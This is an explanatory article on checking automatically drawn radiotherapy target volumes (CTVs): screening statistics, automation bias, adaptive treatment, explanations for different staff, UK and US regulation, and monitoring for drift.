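Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 automatic CTVs, 50 of which have an important error. The screen has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. It flags 45 of the 50 faulty contours and 190 of the 950 sound ones, or 235 in all. It passes the other 765, five of which are faulty.

Of the 765 contours that pass, five (about 0.7%) contain errors, compared with 5% before screening. But only 45 of the 235 flags, or 19%, mark a real error. If better software made only ten errors in 1,000 contours, the same screen would flag nine of those errors along with 198 sound contours, so about one flag in 23 would be correct.

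To catch the remaining five errors, the hospital might run a second screen on the 765 contours that passed. The number of errors left would be

errors left = 50 × 0.10 × m

where m is the probability that the second screen misses an error that the first has missed. Suppose the second screen is as good as the first. If their mistakes are unrelated, m is 0.10, and on average only half an error remains. If the second screen misses the same cases, m is 1 and all five remain. It could still flag another 152 sound contours, so the hospital would get more work and no more safety.

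A weaker check that uses different evidence can do better. Suppose the five errors all depend on pathology reports, which neither screen uses. A comparison with the record that catches only 60% of such errors would find three of the five.

Human checks can overlap in the same way. An ESTRO abstract (2026) reports that a later expert review in the TOPGEAR trial found consistent contouring errors even in cases that reviewers had passed before treatment.

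Flagging an error doesn't correct it, so the outcome also depends on how doctors respond. Suppose that without the screen they correct 60% of important errors, leaving 20 of the 50. The table shows how many errors would remain under different responses to the screen. The correction rates are invented.

| Doctors' response to the screen | Errors left among flagged contours | Errors left among passed contours | Total |
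|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 80% of flagged errors and review the rest as usual | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Correct 80% of flagged errors and approve the rest unseen | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Correct 60% of flagged errors and approve the rest unseen | 18 | 5 | 23 |

In the last row, more errors remain than with no screen, although the screen works as before. Doctors were no more careful with the volumes it flagged, and they stopped checking the ones it passed. This is a realistic danger when there are four false alarms for every real error. The July review describes a similar problem with a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In independent tests, the program missed many cases and gave so many false warnings that staff developed alert fatigue.

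It is therefore safer to use the screen to decide how much time doctors spend on each review than to decide which reviews to skip. If they spend ten minutes on each flagged contour and five on each of the others, the 1,000 contours take about 103 hours, compared with 167 hours at ten minutes each.

### While the patient waits

In ordinary planning, the oncologist often has days between the scan and the first treatment to find a missing report or ask a colleague. In adaptive treatment, staff take a new scan at each session and update the contours while the patient lies on the couch. A slow check can leave these contours out of date, because the bladder fills and the organs move during the review.

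Barragan-Montero and colleagues (2022) consider the need for a physician at every session a major limitation of adaptive treatment. They propose flagging contours by the model's uncertainty. Staff would treat straight away, without a doctor's edits, when uncertainty is low. When it is high, doctors would check and edit the contours offline, with explanations to help if needed. Developers could later use those edits to improve the model.

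The proposal makes good use of limited time, but it doesn't specify what should happen to the patient on the couch when uncertainty is high. Staff could wait for a doctor, use an earlier plan or postpone the session. A hospital has to choose between these before it turns on the flags.

Releasing contours automatically when uncertainty is low is harder to justify for a CTV, because a network can have low uncertainty and still be wrong about which regions to treat. It also conflicts with British guidance. Under the College's recommendations, a trained professional has to review every contour, in adaptive treatment as well as in initial planning.

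A hospital can shorten the daily review by doing the slower checks before the first session. The oncologist decides which regions to treat and checks them against the patient's record and the guideline. Each day, the reviewer then only has to check whether the approved target still fits the patient's anatomy. A program can compare the day's CTV with the approved one and flag a missing region, an unusual change in volume or an edge that has moved too far. If a new finding, such as a node that has started to grow, changes the target itself, the case should go back to ordinary planning.

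False alarms are a bigger problem when the check runs every day. With a specificity of 80%, a patient whose contours were sound in all 20 sessions would have four false alarms on average. If the alarms were independent from day to day, the chance of having none would be about 1%. A screen for adaptive radiotherapy therefore needs a much higher specificity, or a quick second test that radiographers can do on the spot.

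The harm from a missed error depends on whether it recurs and how many sessions the course has. If the software omits a region in one session, the region loses about 3% of its intended dose in a 35-session course and 20% in a five-session course. If the software makes the same mistake every day, the region may never receive its prescribed dose, so staff need to check the sequence of contours as well as each one. The College warns that hospitals using daily imaging often reduce the PTV margin, which leaves less room for a contouring error.

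Adaptive software also has to handle different images, so the College says it should be trained on scans taken on the treatment machine, not on those used for initial planning. The College also considers it essential to have trained staff available. A talk at the ESTRO congress (2026) proposed that radiation therapists, who deliver treatment, coordinate adaptive sessions and sort complex cases from simple ones. They would need written limits beyond which they must stop and call an oncologist.

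### Who needs which explanation

An explanation that helps a developer may be useless to a therapist with a patient on the couch. Developers want to know whether a network has learned the task properly, and Barragan-Montero and colleagues recommend saliency maps during training and validation, when they can help find faults faster. Physicists testing a product want to know what it depends on across many patients. Shapley values for each scan and tests with altered facts can show this, and physicists usually have the time and knowledge to check whether the results are faithful.

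An oncologist approving a contour needs to know whether each region has a valid reason in the patient's record. A list that pairs each region with the sentence supporting it in the record shows this more directly than a heatmap. The Maastricht thesis *From black box to white coat* (2026) warns that heatmaps are hard to interpret and can lead clinicians to wrong conclusions. It considers "what if" explanations more promising, and tests them by changing the size of a tumour and recording when a detection model's output changes. The altered-fact test applies the same idea to a CTV.

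The thesis nevertheless concludes that explanation methods do not yet meet the safety requirements of radiotherapy. An explanation can be a good reason to recheck a region, but reviewers shouldn't approve the region because of it.

Therapists need to know where the problem is and what to do about it, as in "CTV 40% smaller than yesterday: call the oncologist". Patients may want to know whether software drew their target and who checked it, and the College suggests that hospitals have this information ready. Few studies test an explanation with the people meant to use it, so these suggestions about what each group needs are based more on reasoning than on trials.

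### What guidance and regulators require

In the UK, an oncologist usually approves the contour, but a hospital's protocols can give the task to a trained radiographer or dosimetrist. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 set out these legal roles, which stay the same when software draws the contour. The College says that reviewers need dedicated time in their job plans, and it encourages colleagues to include automatically drawn targets and organs in their peer review meetings.

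The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the British health service on treatments and technology, approved nine contouring products in September 2023 for use while researchers gathered more evidence. It required a health professional to review the contours before clinical use.

The College published its guidance in November 2024. *Royal College of Radiologists Guidance Statements on the Use of Auto-contouring* (Mackay, Banfill, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of its recommendations and keeps the principle that the approver has overall responsibility.

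*A joint ESTRO and AAPM guideline for development, clinical validation and reporting* (2024) contains 19 statements, each recommended or highly recommended. AAPM is the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. The guideline's topics include contouring, adaptive treatment and checking models after an update. A later survey of radiotherapy staff, *ROECSG report*, cites the guideline as the source of specific frameworks for introducing AI.

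AAPM (2025) also published advice on how physicists should independently test "black box" systems instead of relying on the vendor's data and procedures. The advice covers radiotherapy equipment in general, but the principle also applies to contouring software. More specific American advice may follow. According to ASTROnews (2026), the magazine of the American Society for Radiation Oncology, a task force is developing practical recommendations for using AI responsibly, including principles for evaluation and commissioning.

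In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates most commercial contouring products as medical devices. According to the July review, most of the radiotherapy products the agency has cleared perform limited tasks, such as contouring, where people can easily supervise the result. The agency has introduced change-control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future updates and how it will test them. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application. A hospital could receive a changed model under an existing clearance, so it needs to know about each update and repeat its own tests.

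British hospitals must also follow medical-device rules. Commercial products normally carry a CE or UKCA mark, by which the manufacturer declares that the product meets those rules. Free open-source software usually has no such mark, and the College warns that a hospital may need further regulatory approval before using it on patients.

A regulatory mark or clearance doesn't show how often a product will leave out a nodal level in a particular hospital. The College acknowledges that there are no agreed passing thresholds for geometric scores. It doesn't require uncertainty maps or explanations, but it suggests showing users the software's uncertainty as one way to limit automation bias.

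### Detecting drift

A product that performs well at first can get worse later. The College lists possible causes, including new types of patient, a change in treatment guidelines and an update to the CT scanner's image processing. An unchanged model can also behave differently on new hardware or with an updated software library.

To measure staff's edits, the hospital has to keep the original automatic contour as well as the approved one. The original file usually records the software version, but the College warns that this information can disappear as files move between systems and recommends archiving the original. For a CTV, the log should also give the reason for each large edit, such as "level IV missing" or "pathology report not used", because a count of changed voxels doesn't show whether staff corrected an error like these or only smoothed the edge.

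The College recommends testing the software at least once a year, and after any change to the imaging system, on a library of scans where the hospital already knows how well the software performs. This detects changes in the software but will miss changes in patients or scanners if all the scans in the library are old, so the College advises adding new cases over time.

A third source of information is a small sample of patients whom a clinician contours without seeing the automatic version. The College already suggests some manual contouring to maintain skills, and that work can also provide this sample. Comparing these blind contours with the approved ones helps explain why editing has changed.

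| Edits | Score on the test library | Gap between approved and blind contours | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Same | Same | Staff leave harmless differences alone |
| Fewer | Same | Larger | Automation bias |
| More | Same | Same | Patients, scans or local practice have changed |
| More | Worse | Same | The software has changed |

Small numbers make drift hard to detect quickly. Suppose a hospital draws 40 CTVs a month, 5% of them normally need a major correction, and five or more such corrections in a month trigger an investigation. Chance alone would trigger an investigation in about one month in 20. If the true rate doubled to 10%, the probability of triggering an investigation would be only 37% in any given month and 75% within three months. A missing required region should therefore trigger an investigation the first time it happens.

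The hospital also has to recheck some of the contours that passed the screen. In the 1,000-contour example, a random sample of 100 from the 765 passed contours would have about an even chance of containing none of the five errors, so finding no errors in the sample provides only limited reassurance.

*Quality Assurance for AI-Based Applications in Radiation Therapy*, by Claessens, Seller Oria and colleagues, links the checks on individual patients to those on the software. According to an online summary of the paper, too many failures in individual patients should lead to a routine test of the model on reference data. If the model does badly, the hospital may have to commission it again. In the meantime, it makes sense to return to manual contouring for the affected structure.

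Clinicians' ratings are useful for monitoring only if everyone keeps using the same scale. An ESTRO abstract (2026) reported 126 rating scales in 132 studies of automatic contours, and other papers had reused only three of them word for word. De Biase and colleagues recommend monitoring dose and patient outcomes as well as geometry. Outcomes are the most important measure but also the slowest, because a recurrence outside the treated area may appear years after the software left that area out of the target.

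No clinic seems to have published how many faulty CTVs its automatic flags caught in routine use. Bangladesh Medical University in Dhaka uses software that draws the GTV, CTV and nearby organs for cervical cancer, which oncologists can then edit, as described in *BAT-RM* (Ahmed, Sanjid and colleagues, 2026). In a study with 13 oncologists and 100 cases, the software cut junior doctors' average contouring time from 152 to 29 minutes and raised their overlap score from 0.899 to 0.965. After the hospital adopted it, patients' waiting time fell from 1–3 days to 2–3 hours.

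That is a large benefit where oncologists are scarce, but neither speed nor average overlap shows how many errors reached treatment. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, calls a contouring model unsafe if it saves time but creates hidden target misses. To show that its flags prevent such misses, a clinic would have to report how many flags were real errors, how many of those errors doctors corrected, and how many errors a random recheck found among the contours that had passed the checks.
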